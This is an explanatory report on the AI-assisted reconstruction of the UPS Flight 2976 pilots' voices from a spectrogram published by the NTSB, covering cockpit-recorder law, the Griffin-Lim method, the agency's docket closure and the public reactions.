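# Reactions to the AI-Recreated Voices of the Pilots Killed on UPS Flight 2976

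## The crash, the cockpit recorder and the ban on releasing its audio

UPS Flight 2976, a cargo flight, crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, killing its three pilots and twelve people on the ground. In May 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published an image of sound from the plane's cockpit voice recorder. Within about two days, members of the public had used AI coding tools to turn the image back into audio, and approximations of the dead pilots' voices were circulating online. The NTSB publishes written transcripts of cockpit recordings but does not release the sound. Rules written long before these tools existed determine whether the people who posted the clips broke the law and whether the pilots' employer and union were free to talk about them.

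### The crash

The aircraft was an MD-11F, a three-engined freighter bound for Honolulu. Just after the nose lifted for takeoff, the left engine and the pylon that joined it to the wing broke away, and fire started on the engine and near the pylon's attachment point. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026 says the flight data look normal until 17:13:11, about 20 seconds before they end. The plane gained almost no height and came down on buildings beyond the runway. Investigators later found fatigue cracking all the way around a bearing race, a metal ring inside the pylon's rear mount.

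The pilots in the cockpit were Captain Richard Wartenberg, 57; First Officer Lee Truitt, 45, who was flying the takeoff; and relief officer Captain Dana Diamond, 62. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy (2026) said in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* that the crash killed 15 people, one of whom died 51 days later, and injured 23.

Josh Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, that UPS has told the NTSB the crash was inevitable once the pylon was gone. Funk wrote in July that the agency might not publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027. The investigation was therefore still open when the clips appeared, and the restrictions that come with that were in force.

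### Who may listen to a cockpit recording

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-resistant device that stores the sound of the cockpit. US regulators first required them in 1964 (*Written Statement of Christopher Julius, NTSB*, 2004). The airworthiness rules reprinted in the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) require four channels. Two record the microphones and headsets at the two pilots' stations, one records any further crew station or the passenger loudspeaker, and one records an area microphone mounted in the cockpit. The area microphone picks up many sounds that are never transmitted by radio, including crew conversation, alarms, sliding seats, wiper motors and the engines. A recorder holds 30 minutes or two hours of audio, so it can also preserve conversations from well before anything went wrong.

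NTSB staff may not open or play a recorder at the crash site or at the airline. They take it to the agency's laboratory in Washington, where a specialist copies the entire recording without filtering it. The specialist may brief the investigator-in-charge by phone on anything urgent, but may never play the recording over the phone or email its contents.

Four people at the NTSB may listen to a cockpit recording without approval: the recorder specialist, the investigator-in-charge, the director of Aviation Safety and the director of Research and Engineering. Other staff need approval, and everyone signs a log. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB from 2017 to 2021, wrote in an article for Informa Markets that he could not enter the recorder laboratory without an escort, even as chairman with a top-secret clearance.

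To produce a transcript, the NTSB convenes a CVR group led by the CVR specialist. It must invite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and usually also invites the aircraft's maker, its operator and the pilots' union. Each normally gets one seat. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on that type of aircraft. Some members join because they know the crew's voices, so the group may include a colleague of the dead pilots.

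Members sign a nondisclosure agreement before they hear the recording. They may discuss it only with one another, and only during the meeting. Sumwalt said members take notes on blue paper that the NTSB hands out, collects and counts at the end of the day, and then destroys. He also remembered members leaving their phones in lockers outside. The handbook, however, lets members use a mobile device to look up manuals and charts, but not to text or call.

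Transcription is slow. The group first listens to the whole recording without pausing. Then the specialist replays it phrase by phrase, sometimes word by word, and types what the members agree they heard while they watch the text on monitors. If they can't agree, the transcript may note the disagreement. For a noise with a distinctive source, they write "sound similar to" and name the source. They may not add any interpretation. The draft contains all the conversation in the period under study, and the two directors then decide what to cut as irrelevant to the accident. In the published version, according to Sumwalt, @ replaces a person's name and # replaces an expletive.

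The transcript lists words, sounds and times. Readers can learn from it what the pilots said and when, but hardly anything about how they sounded, which is what much of the later argument over the UPS clips is about.

Under the handbook, surviving crew members may hear the recording afterwards as a courtesy, but there is no such provision for the relatives of crew members who died. Relatives would need explicit approval from the two directors, like any other outsider, so a pilot's family may well never have heard a recording that strangers are now approximating online.

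All these precautions rest on the assumption that only someone who has listened to a recording can leak it. Sumwalt said that if a recording got out, it "had to come from one of those people" who had signed the log. The people who recreated the UPS audio had never been in the room. They worked from a spectrogram, a picture of sound, which the NTSB had made while trying to identify a noise on the recording. The agency calls this a sound spectrum study and treats it as a separate job from the transcript. The handbook's section on these studies covers who may order one and who may take part, but it has no rule about publishing the spectrograms.

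### The docket and the parties

The picture reached the public through the docket, the online file of evidence that the NTSB opens for each investigation. Staff withhold the CVR report and transcript, leaving a placeholder in the docket, until most of the other factual reports are ready. The docket for Flight 2976 opened on the morning of 19 May 2026, the first day of a two-day hearing. Seattle Medium reported that it held thousands of pages, video of the engine coming off, the cockpit transcript and a PDF analysing the spectrogram. The NTSB (2026) said in its closing remarks that the hearing's transcript and exhibits would follow.

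Much of the material in an NTSB docket depends on the work of "parties", which are companies, unions and agencies that lend the NTSB technical staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the investigator-in-charge chooses them from organizations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply qualified people. Only the FAA has a right to take part. A party's representative may not hold a legal position or act for claimants or insurers, and a party that disobeys instructions can lose its status.

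Seven organisations became parties to this investigation, according to the NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026):

- the FAA
- UPS
- Boeing
- the Independent Pilots Association (IPA), the union of UPS's pilots
- General Electric (GE) Aerospace
- the Teamsters Airline Division
- Collins Aerospace

The hearing in May had a shorter list of parties than the investigation: Boeing, the FAA, the Teamsters, UPS and the maintenance company ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace. The NTSB designates parties to a hearing separately, by their expertise on its topics, which in this case were maintenance reporting and pylon design. The absence of the IPA, the pilots' union, therefore doesn't mean it had left the investigation. The pilots' families were not on the hearing's list or the investigation's.

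Under the disclosure rule, a party to an investigation may not release information obtained during it before the NTSB makes that information public, with narrow exceptions. The party may pass information to people in its own organisation who need it to fix a safety problem. At the scene of an accident, the NTSB's spokesperson gives out the facts. The investigator-in-charge must approve any other release of factual information, including a bulletin to employees or customers. The regulation defers to the statute on recordings and transcripts. Members of the CVR group are also bound by the nondisclosure agreement, and a breach means dismissal from the investigation and possibly "further legal sanction".

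The regulation, as worded, would have done little to stop UPS or the IPA from reacting to the clips. It covers investigative information, and a statement that the clips were cruel to the families would disclose none. Saying whether a clip matched the real recording would be different, because only someone who had heard the recording could know. A cautious lawyer might still advise saying nothing while the investigation ran, but the rule alone can't explain a party's complete silence.

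### What the statute forbids, and to whom

Section 1114(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bans the release of cockpit audio. Under its first paragraph, the NTSB "may not disclose publicly any part of" a cockpit voice or video recording, or of a transcript of what crew members and ground stations said to one another, if it relates to an accident the agency has investigated. A later release of the Code has the same wording.

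As an exception, the second paragraph requires the Board to publish any part of the transcript that it decides is relevant to the accident. The Board must do this at the time of its public hearing or, if it holds none, when most of the other factual reports go into the docket. A third paragraph allows the Board to refer to cockpit recordings at any time when it makes safety recommendations.

So the NTSB had to publish the relevant parts of the UPS transcript in May 2026, but the subsection does not require it to post a spectrogram.

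Congress first enacted the ban in October 1982, but press accounts often date it later. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, an NPR report, traces the law to the 1988 crash of Delta Flight 1141 and the later release of its cockpit audio, and Sumwalt gives much the same account. Julius explained that the Delta broadcast was a large part of the reason for a 1990 act, which restricted how parties to lawsuits could obtain recordings.

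As written, the ban names only "the Board", so it does not reach a member of the public who posts a reconstruction. Congress wrote separate provisions to restrain other people. The section of the U.S. Code that followed from the Delta affair limits what a party to a court case may obtain, and it requires judges to issue protective orders over any recording they let into a case. An engineer working at home from a PDF on a public website is not a litigant and has not signed a nondisclosure agreement.

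The penalty section of this chapter of the U.S. Code sets a civil fine for breaches of four listed provisions, but section 1114 is not one of them. The statute caps the fine at $1,000, which the NTSB had raised with inflation to $1,850 by 2022. The penalty section also sets a criminal penalty for people who knowingly take, hide or withhold parts of a crashed aircraft or property that was aboard.

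The agency's own people have read the ban this way before. In January 2000 the NBC programme *Dateline* aired part of the cockpit recording from American Airlines Flight 965, which had crashed in Colombia in 1995. Somebody outside the NTSB had leaked it. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, said that he was dismayed and that the broadcast was "inappropriate". He described the law as one that "prohibited the government" from releasing the audio, and his statement did not accuse NBC of breaking it. Sumwalt goes further: once the NTSB hands a recording back to the aircraft's owner, he wrote, nothing prohibits the owner from releasing it. (The 1990 restrictions still apply to recordings that change hands in a lawsuit.)

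This casts doubt on some accounts of the UPS clips. The OECD incident database entry *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* states that sharing the audio "violated federal privacy laws", but it names no law, and its text is labelled as AI-generated. The aviation magazine Flying stated in a summary box above its article that the practice "violates federal law". In a later copy of the article with a different box, Flying wrote only that people were reconstructing audio "despite" a law against releasing the actual recordings.

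The mistake probably came from reading part of the agency's announcement out of context. On 21 May the NTSB (2026) stated that it does not release cockpit audio and that federal law "prohibits such public release", where "such" refers to release by the NTSB. Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots' voices* (2026) correctly describes a law that prohibits investigators from releasing the audio. Section 1114(c) does not support the claim that the people who posted the clips broke federal law. State law on privacy, or on the use of a dead person's voice, is a separate matter.

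If anyone came close to breaching the ban, the NTSB did. The statute covers "any part" of a recording, and a picture from which a stranger can recover intelligible speech is arguably part of the recording in another form. But the statute refers to recordings and transcripts, and a spectrogram is on its face a measurement made from a recording, which the agency published as engineering analysis. In 2018 Congress allowed the release of relevant still images from cockpit video and required the Board to protect the identity of anyone in them, including the dead, but it wrote nothing about pictures of sound. The statute doesn't settle whether the ban covers them, and which reading is stronger depends on how much of the pilots' speech was really in the image.

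## How the pilots' voices were recreated from a published image

Amateurs recovered intelligible words from the image with a method that two engineers published in 1984, and used AI tools to write the code. On the available evidence, the clips are rough copies of a real recording rather than new speech generated to sound like the pilots, though press coverage often failed to distinguish the two.

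### From the docket to X and Reddit

NTSB investigators heard an unidentified high-pitched ringing on the cockpit recording, beginning just after the plane's nose lifted for takeoff. They put its main frequency at about 6.35 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of vibrations a second) and found a second unidentified tone at about 2.1 kHz. Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF* reports that engineers recorded various cockpit sounds in another MD-11 and compared the spectrograms to look for a match. The week after the hearing, Michigan Public reported that the source of the ringing was still unknown.

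According to the NTSB, the ringing started at 17:13:05.5 and continued until the recording stopped. The flight data run for only about 25 seconds after the ringing started. An image of all the ringing would therefore also include nearly everything the crew said during the emergency.

Geryani (2026) explained the image differently in *AI Was Used to Recreate the Voices of Dead Pilots*, an article on the technology site Firethering. He wrote that the NTSB included the spectrogram as a compromise because it could not release the audio. He cited no source for this, and the search for the ringing adequately explains the image.

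On 20 May, the day after the docket opened, Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos about space and aviation, posted on X that the NTSB had released an image of a spectrogram. He doubted this was wise, "since you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from it. Claburn (2026) called the post a warning to the agency in *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*, an article for The Register. Manley, however, later described the post as idle speculation, and he has since deleted it.

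Some of his followers took the remark as a challenge. One was John McElhone, who often uses AI tools to write code and runs a small company that makes electrical turbines. He told NPR that he knew nothing about audio and that turning the spectrograms back into sound took him about ten minutes. He did not post the result.

Other people did post their reconstructions. In the CNN article *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, Skores described a clip of the last 30 seconds of the flight. The date of the first upload is uncertain, and Jalopnik left open whether Manley's post prompted the attempts or people had the idea independently. Someone must have uploaded audio by 3:07 p.m. Washington time on 21 May, when the NTSB (2026) announced on X that it knew of the reconstructions and had taken its docket system offline. The agency also urged X and Reddit to remove the posts.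 The audio was still on X when Claburn's article appeared on the evening of 22 May.

### What a spectrogram keeps and what it loses

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. To draw a spectrogram, software cuts the list into short overlapping excerpts and works out how much of each frequency every excerpt contains. The calculation is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT):

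$$X[m,k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n+mH]\,w[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $N$ is the number of samples in an excerpt, and $H$ is the number of samples between the starts of consecutive excerpts. The window function $w$ fades each excerpt in and out so that the cuts don't add clicks. The result is one complex number for each excerpt $m$ and each frequency $k$.

That number can be written as $X=|X|e^{i\varphi}$. The magnitude, $|X|$, measures how strong the frequency is in that excerpt. The phase, $\varphi$, measures how far through its cycle the wave was when the excerpt began (at a crest, for example, or halfway down to a trough). A spectrogram shows each magnitude as the brightness or colour of one point and omits the phase.

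With both magnitude and phase, a computer can reverse the calculation and recover the recording. The missing phase rules out this direct inversion, as *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), a paper on simulating hearing, points out. If the phases are wrong, the excerpts clash where they overlap, and a crest in one cancels a trough in the next. Several commenters under Slashdot's *NTSB Wants PDF Removed After It Exposed Final Cockpit Audio* mistakenly assumed that direct inversion was all the hobbyists had done. One described the technology as "just an inverse FFT", the standard fast way of running a Fourier transform in reverse.

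For example, a recording might have 16,000 samples a second and excerpts of 1,024 samples, though the NTSB may have used other numbers. Each excerpt would last 1,024 ÷ 16,000 = 0.064 seconds, or 64 milliseconds. Neighbouring rows in the picture would be 16,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 15.6 hertz (Hz) apart, so 513 rows would cover the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz. A steady ringing at 6.35 kHz would appear as a bright horizontal line near row 406.

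Shorter excerpts would give finer timing but coarser frequency. The Macaulay Library's *From Sound to Images, Part 1* (2021), a guide to spectrograms of birdsong, lists this trade-off among the basic choices in making a spectrogram. With 256 samples, each excerpt lasts 16 milliseconds, but the frequencies are 62.5 Hz apart. An engineer looking for a steady tone has good reason to prefer the long excerpt, which also suits voices fairly well. The overtones of an adult's voice are usually at least 100 Hz apart, so the long excerpt's 15.6 Hz spacing separates them and preserves the speaker's pitch, although very short consonants blur.

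The NTSB could not have cropped the speech out of the image without also losing one of the two tones that investigators were trying to identify. People easily understand each other over an old-fashioned telephone line, which carries nothing above roughly 3.4 kHz. An image showing both the ringing at 6.35 kHz and the second tone at 2.1 kHz has to include much of that range.

### How the Griffin-Lim algorithm fills the gap

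The lost phase can be recovered approximately because the excerpts overlap. If each excerpt in the example starts 256 samples after the one before, almost every sample falls inside four excerpts. Thirty seconds of sound contains 480,000 samples, while the picture has about 1,875 columns of 513 points, or some 960,000 magnitudes, which is about two for every sample. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a chapter of an online speech-processing textbook, explains that a single magnitude can't determine both parts of a complex number, but a collection of related magnitudes can.

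Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published their way of exploiting this in 1984. The algorithm starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly:

1. Give every point in the picture a random phase.
2. Run the STFT backwards to get a waveform. It sounds wrong, because the random phases conflict where the excerpts overlap.
3. Run the STFT forwards on that waveform. The new phases come from an actual sound, so they are consistent with one another, but the magnitudes no longer match the picture.
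4. Keep the new phases, put the picture's magnitudes back, and return to step 2.

*GLA-Grad++* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, writes the two halves of each round as formulas. With $j$ for the number of the round, $Y_j$ for the current estimate and $\mathcal{G}$ for the STFT, they are:

$$Y'_j=|X|\,\frac{Y_j}{|Y_j|},\qquad Y_{j+1}=\mathcal{G}\{\mathcal{G}^{-1}\{Y'_j\}\}$$

Dividing $Y_j$ by its magnitude leaves only its phase, and multiplying by $|X|$ restores the brightness in the picture. The second formula converts the result to a waveform and back. The mismatch with the picture shrinks each round until the estimate settles.

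Griffin-Lim may settle on the wrong signal. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012), which proposes a rival method, reports that this happens often, even with exact magnitudes and several random starts. In Aalto University's demonstration with two pure tones, the algorithm recovers the higher one decently but gets stuck on the lower one. It does better with speech. In the same chapter's test on a voice, with 30-millisecond excerpts and 32 rounds, the quality is good overall but the distortion is easy to hear.

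### How close the clips come to the recording

Skores described background noise and echoes in the clip. Some of the noise was presumably in the cockpit itself, but Griffin-Lim tends to add echoes. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) lists "extra reverberation and phasiness" as the method's usual flaws in speech. Phasiness is a hollow, smeared quality.

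Working from a published figure degrades the recreated audio further. A colour scale has a limited number of steps, and sounds quieter than the lowest step are lost. Anything printed over the plot also becomes sound. A horizontal gridline becomes a steady tone, and a vertical one becomes a click.

The size of the image matters most. One Slashdot commenter was impressed that anyone could get 30 seconds of recognisable audio from an ordinary figure in a PDF. Another said the embedded image was far more detailed than the NTSB needed and that shrinking it would have been enough. The second commenter has the better argument. The example's 1,875 columns would fit across an ordinary high-definition screen, so recovering the audio does not require an unusually large image. If the agency had shrunk such an image to 300 columns, each would have covered a tenth of a second, which is longer than most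 consonants. The ringing would still have appeared as a clear line, but most of the words would probably have been lost.

The spectrogram's magnitudes preserve more than a transcript does. They show when each sound occurred, how high the speaker's pitch was and how it moved, and which resonances were strong. Those resonances help distinguish one person's voice from another's. Hoarseness or a tremor in the recreated audio is less reliable, because phase errors can roughen or smear a voice in similar ways. Listeners' claims about how quickly or steadily a pilot spoke are therefore better supported than claims about strain in his voice.

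Only the small group that has heard the recording can check a clip against it. The NTSB's *Docket Status*, the statement that replaced the docket on the agency's website, calls the clips "approximations" but doesn't say how close they are. An anonymous Slashdot commenter wrote that the audio online matches the official transcript. This is weak evidence, because people make out words in muddy audio much more easily when they have already read them. A better test would be to ask people who had never seen the transcript to write down what they heard in a clip.

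### What AI contributed

McElhone played down the role of AI, telling NPR that it "is just using tools that already exist" and that somebody could write the same code by hand, though it would take much longer. Aalto University's chapter supports his claim about the core of the job. Its Griffin-Lim loop for speech is four commands that anyone can copy, written in Python, a common programming language.

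The fiddly part is converting the picture into the numbers those commands need. Someone has to find the edges of the plot and match its colours to loudness, its rows to frequencies and its columns to times. None of this is difficult for an audio engineer, but someone who doesn't know what a Fourier transform is would struggle even to list the steps. A coding tool can list them and write the program.

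Homendy blamed "emerging technology", but Claburn and Jalopnik both objected that the technique dates from 1984. Slashdot commenters cited other precedents, including a program available since about 2008 and "pattern playback", a mid-century machine that scanned spectrograms and turned them back into sound. An NTSB spokesperson told CNN that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture", but given these precedents, that can only have been true of people at the agency.

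The critics are right about the mathematics, but they underrate how few people could previously have used it on a whim. Before coding tools, mostly people who worked with sound could do this, and one of them would have had to read an NTSB docket and want to hear the recording. In May 2026, a turbine maker with no knowledge of audio did it in ten minutes. Until then, the NTSB had unknowingly relied on a shortage of people with both the skill and the inclination.

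The agency's explanation of how the voices were recreated from the image changed slightly. In its 21 May statement, the agency credited "advances in image recognition and computational methods" and did not mention AI. By the end of the month, its spokesman Peter Knudson had told NPR that artificial intelligence might allow people to reconstruct approximations of cockpit audio from such images.

### Whether anyone generated speech from the transcript

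Geryani gave a different account, in which people used AI tools to combine the spectrogram with the published transcript. If so, some of the speech might be AI-generated rather than recovered from the spectrogram. But he didn't name anyone who had done this or describe a clip in which the result could be heard.

The strongest evidence that the clip was converted from the published figure, rather than generated from a transcript, is in Skores's report. Besides the last 30 seconds of the flight, the clip contained recordings of tests that the NTSB had done on another aircraft, which were used for comparison in investigating the ringing. Converting the whole figure would reproduce these sounds automatically, but someone who asked a speech generator to read out a transcript would have no reason to include them and no easy way to produce them. The echoes in the clip also suggest conversion, since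 generated speech is normally clean.

This evidence covers only the clip that CNN described, but several people posted audio. One of them could have cleaned up a reconstruction with newer software without saying so, though neither Skores nor Claburn reported that anyone did. The method in the 2018 paper on phase reconstruction estimates the phases with a neural network, and *GLA-Grad++* uses Griffin-Lim to guide a model that generates speech. Models like these learn from recordings of other people, so some of the detail they add to a voice comes from those recordings.

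The transcript may also have helped in more innocent ways. A hobbyist could use it to check that the output made sense or to find the right moment in the clip, without adding any words to the recreated speech.

Some of the confusion may come from a separate project, mentioned by Claburn, in which someone recreated the accident with a flight simulator and the text of the transcript. A reader who came across both recreations could easily think they were the same project.

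### Which words fit

The NTSB's word, "reconstructed," is the most accurate description of the clips, especially alongside "approximations." The people who made them worked backwards from measurements of a real sound and had to estimate what the measurements left out.

Godlewski's article in *Flying* is headlined *NTSB: UPS Cockpit Voice Recordings Fabricated With AI*. A photo caption says that, according to the NTSB, individuals used AI to "animate the crash transcripts", but the agency's statement doesn't mention transcripts. The article's text correctly describes approximations of cockpit audio that somebody reconstructed from sound spectrum imagery. A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that the pilots never made the sounds in the clip, but the evidence is against that.

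Homendy used the word "manipulated", which is literally true because the makers processed an image heavily and the algorithm supplied its own phases. But most people would take the word to mean that somebody had altered what the pilots said, and she gave no example of that. She may have been describing the posts as a whole, including their captions and edits, rather than the sound itself. Her post also said that the technology could "extract" cockpit audio from the agency's data, which implies that the data already contained the audio.

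"Cloned" is the least accurate word for what happened here. Cloning a voice means giving a model samples of someone speaking so that it can produce sentences the person may never have said. Nothing in McElhone's account or the NTSB's statement suggests that anyone did this, and the method they describe needs no sample of a pilot's voice. AeroXplorer's *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* notes that pilots' voices often appear in training videos, interviews and public recordings. Those samples could be used to make a realistic fake cockpit exchange after a future crash.

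A clip made from the spectrogram takes its pitch and pace from the pilots, even if the rest of the sound is badly reproduced, so it can give a listener some idea of how the crew behaved. The tone of a cloned voice can't, because its maker could have it read the published transcript in a panic or in a monotone.

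## How the safety board, a former investigator and hobbyists responded

The NTSB responded to the clips by closing all its public dockets, most of which had nothing to do with UPS, and asking social media companies to remove the clips. By 30 May it had reopened most of the dockets. Hardly anyone is on record defending the clips under their own name. People argued mainly about who was to blame for the clips, whether anyone learned anything from them, and whether closing all the dockets was sensible.

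### Closing and reopening the dockets

The closure began on 21 May, the day after the hearing ended. It covered thousands of investigations, and Michigan Public called it unprecedented. Wood's *NTSB puts accident dockets online* (2009) reports that the NTSB put its dockets, which contain the evidence behind its findings, on the web on 1 June 2009. Mark Rosenker, then the agency's acting chairman, expected easy access to enhance its reputation for thorough investigations.

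A spokesperson told Skores that the agency was checking for anything else that could compromise somebody's privacy, now that it understood "the possibility of a digital recreation". Other dockets could easily have contained images of other crews' voices, since the spokesperson said the agency had been doing "this type of thing for years".

WDRB (2026), a Louisville television station, reported that the agency gave no date for reopening. The agency restored general access within days, but held back 42 investigations, including Flight 2976, according to *NTSB Restores Public Docket as It Reviews AI Recreated Cockpit Audio*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. By 30 May, the UPS docket was open again and 41 others were still under review, agency spokesman Knudson told Michigan Public. The two figures are consistent if only the UPS docket reopened in between. Michigan Public did not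 report whether the reopened docket included the spectrogram.

It is unclear what happened to the 41 dockets after that. Knudson's account of them is the latest available, and as of early December 2026 the NTSB does not appear to have announced a new rule on publishing spectrograms. The agency still tells the public what its staff hear on cockpit recorders. In September it was about to release a readout from the recorder of an Amazon Air cargo plane that had overrun a runway in a crash that killed five people, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026). But a readout presumably gives the contents in words, so it doesn't indicate how the agency would handle spectrograms.

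Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots* suggested that the NTSB might stop uploading graphic representations of audio. MiGFlug's *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells fighter-jet rides, predicted fewer raw spectrograms and more processed or redacted ones. Neither cited anyone at the agency, so these predictions are guesses.

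### Homendy's reasons

Homendy wrote on X that it was "deeply troubling" that people could extract cockpit audio from data the agency shares to help the public understand an accident. She said the laws against releasing the audio exist to protect privacy and the integrity of NTSB investigations, and out of respect for victims and their families. These are reasons for the NTSB to withhold a recording, and some apply better than others to a clip made by someone outside the agency.

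The privacy at stake in the clips was mostly in the pilots' voices. The NTSB's statement referred to the "highly sensitive nature of verbal communications inside the cockpit", but the board had already published the relevant communications, as the law required. Anyone could read what the pilots said in their last half-minute, and the clips added the sound of them saying it. A defender of the clips therefore can't answer Homendy by pointing out that the words were already public.

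It is harder to see how the clips threatened the integrity of the investigation. Investigators had already transcribed the real recording, and the open questions at the hearing were about bearings, maintenance reports and pylon design. A rough copy of the pilots' voices could hardly change the answers. Homendy may have been thinking of later investigations, since pilots who expect strangers to hear them may speak less freely. She may also have feared that people would believe doctored audio over the official account while the final report was still months away. That would be a real problem, but nobody has pointed to a clip that added words the pilots didn't say.

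Some people supported the agency because they assumed that such clips existed. The only reader comment under Ryan's article *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*, on the aviation site AVweb, applauded the NTSB if the problem was people using AI to make misinformation videos. AeroXplorer went much further, reporting that the NTSB had told the public to disregard clips that "falsely claim to capture" the crew's final exchanges. The agency's known statements contain no such warning. The AeroXplorer article's other unsourced claims are also hard to trust, because it was published seven months after the crash yet told readers to expect a preliminary report within 30 days of the crash.

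Homendy's third reason, respect, doesn't depend on whether the clips misled anyone. If anything, a more faithful clip is more disrespectful to a family that didn't want it published. This creates some tension in her post, where she called the clips both "disgusting" and "manipulated", because the more the makers distorted the voices, the less of the pilots' privacy they exposed. Both complaints can be partly true of a noisy clip with a recognisable voice, but only the complaint about respect would apply to a perfect reconstruction.

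### What the platforms did

Homendy said the agency was urging "X, Reddit, and others" to take the posts down, but it could do little more than that. The ban on releasing cockpit audio binds the NTSB, so the agency could not tell a platform that its users had broken the ban. Companies usually get recordings removed quickly by claiming copyright, but the NTSB could not easily do this because US law gives federal agencies no copyright in what their own staff produce, including the spectrogram.

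Neither X nor Reddit appears to have replied publicly. The only direct evidence of what they did comes from Claburn, who found the audio still available on X more than a day after the NTSB's announcement. It is unknown whether X removed it later or what Reddit did with any copies posted there. AeroXplorer reported that pilot unions had also asked platforms to remove the recordings, but did not name the unions.

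The number of people who heard the clips is just as uncertain. AeroXplorer's figure of "millions of views" has no source. There are better numbers for the NTSB's announcement, which had some 162,000 views about three hours after it was posted on X and 334,000 about eleven hours later, according to two copies of the thread. The agency needed to explain why its website was offline. In doing so, it also told a large audience that the audio existed, though nobody knows how many of them went looking for it.

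### Berman and the comparison with actors

Cockpit transcripts have long been used as scripts. The play *Charlie Victor Romeo*, first staged in New York in 1999, takes its dialogue from the transcripts of real accidents. Television series about air disasters do much the same in mock cockpits. Someone might ask why a noisy 30-second clip is objectionable if it is acceptable to perform a dead crew's last words for a paying audience.

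Ben Berman, a former NTSB investigator and airline pilot, thought the clips were worse than these dramatizations. His view is useful because he had both worked for the agency that keeps the recordings secret and flown with a cockpit recorder running.

His ranking makes sense if the harm comes from hearing the actual person. A play and a reconstruction can use the same words about the same deaths, and a play's producers don't need a family's permission to quote a public transcript. But a relative who comes across the clip on X may recognise the voice of someone they knew, whereas at the play they would hear a stranger and could say that the stranger got it wrong.

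A reasonable objection is that actors can mislead an audience more than the clips did. An actor has to choose a tone, and a director who wants tension may choose panic, while the clips at least kept the pilots' own pitch and timing.

But the clip tells a listener more about the pilots because it exposes more of them, so greater accuracy here means less privacy. Berman's comparison is still sound as a judgment about intrusion. The objection shows only that listeners learned something from that intrusion.

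By the same comparison, the flight-simulator recreation based on the transcript is in the same category as the play. Homendy objected to audio extracted from the agency's data, so her complaint would not cover a simulation made from words the NTSB had published on purpose.

### Manley's second thoughts

Manley, whose post on X gave some of his followers the idea, soon sided with the agency. About two hours after the NTSB announced the closure, he replied, "Thanks for looking into this." By the end of the month, he had told Michigan Public that the NTSB should not have published the spectrograms and that his own mistake was "to idly speculate in public on something that could have serious legal consequences". He said he wished he had looked into it more himself or just told the NTSB.

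Computer security researchers call the second option coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a weakness tells whoever can fix it, and waits for the fix before telling everyone else. This might well have worked here, since the NTSB moved fast enough once it knew of the problem. Manley posted on 20 May, only a day after the docket opened, and a private message would have given the agency a chance to withdraw one PDF before many people had noticed it.

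A quiet warning would have improved the odds, but it might still have failed. Other people had already had access to the file for a day, the method was decades old, and somebody else may have had the same idea independently.

Manley was also right that the agency shared the blame, although it conceded very little in its statements. In January the NTSB had shown reporters a soundproofed room where its staff play cockpit recordings. Chris Babcock, an NTSB engineer, told them the agency works there because it gives "a really high level of protection to the actual audio". After the clips appeared, Knudson still stressed the agency's "longstanding procedures" for protecting recordings. Those procedures did protect the recording itself, but nobody had thought to apply them to a picture of it.

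Several people who replied to the NTSB on X wanted a plainer admission. One rewrote the announcement to say that the NTSB "screwed up" and had inadvertently released the recording. Another wrote that the agency apparently does release cockpit audio, "just in a weird file format". These jokes are fair, but they leave out the people who turned the image into sound and then chose to post it. Making the audio and posting it were separate decisions, since McElhone made his own reconstruction and kept it off the internet.

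### What a listener learns that a reader doesn't

Manley told Michigan Public that the audio made the crew seem more professional, because the pilots "sounded a lot calmer" than he had expected from the transcript.

This is one man's impression of a rough copy, but it is plausible. A transcript of an emergency lists short, timestamped phrases, and a reader who knows how it ends will probably imagine some panic. The NTSB's transcribers can't correct this by adding "in a level voice", because that would count as interpretation. So even a word-perfect transcript can give readers the wrong idea of the speakers. The clip is a better corrective if Manley was responding to the pace of the speech rather than to a lack of strain.

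Knowing that the crew stayed calm doesn't necessarily help prevent a crash, though. The investigators could already hear how the pilots sounded, much better than anyone on X could. If UPS is right that the crash was inevitable once the pylon came off, the crew's composure made no difference to the outcome.

One person who replied to the NTSB asked whether investigators would study how the flight might have gone if the crew had acted differently. The question is reasonable, but investigators couldn't answer it from the clip. They would need the flight data and a simulator to find out what the aircraft could still do, and the pilots' tone of voice wouldn't help with that.

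A crew's tone is more informative in other accidents, for example when a captain sounds irritated and the first officer then hesitates to correct him. A transcript might show the hesitation as a four-second gap but miss the irritation. However, the recordings from which the public could learn most also tend to be the ones that would most damage a pilot's reputation if published. Investigators can listen to them on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

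The ringing noise is a better argument for letting more people listen, because the NTSB still had not identified it after the hearing. A retired MD-11 mechanic might know the noise at once on hearing it, but would never recognise it from a bright line on a chart.

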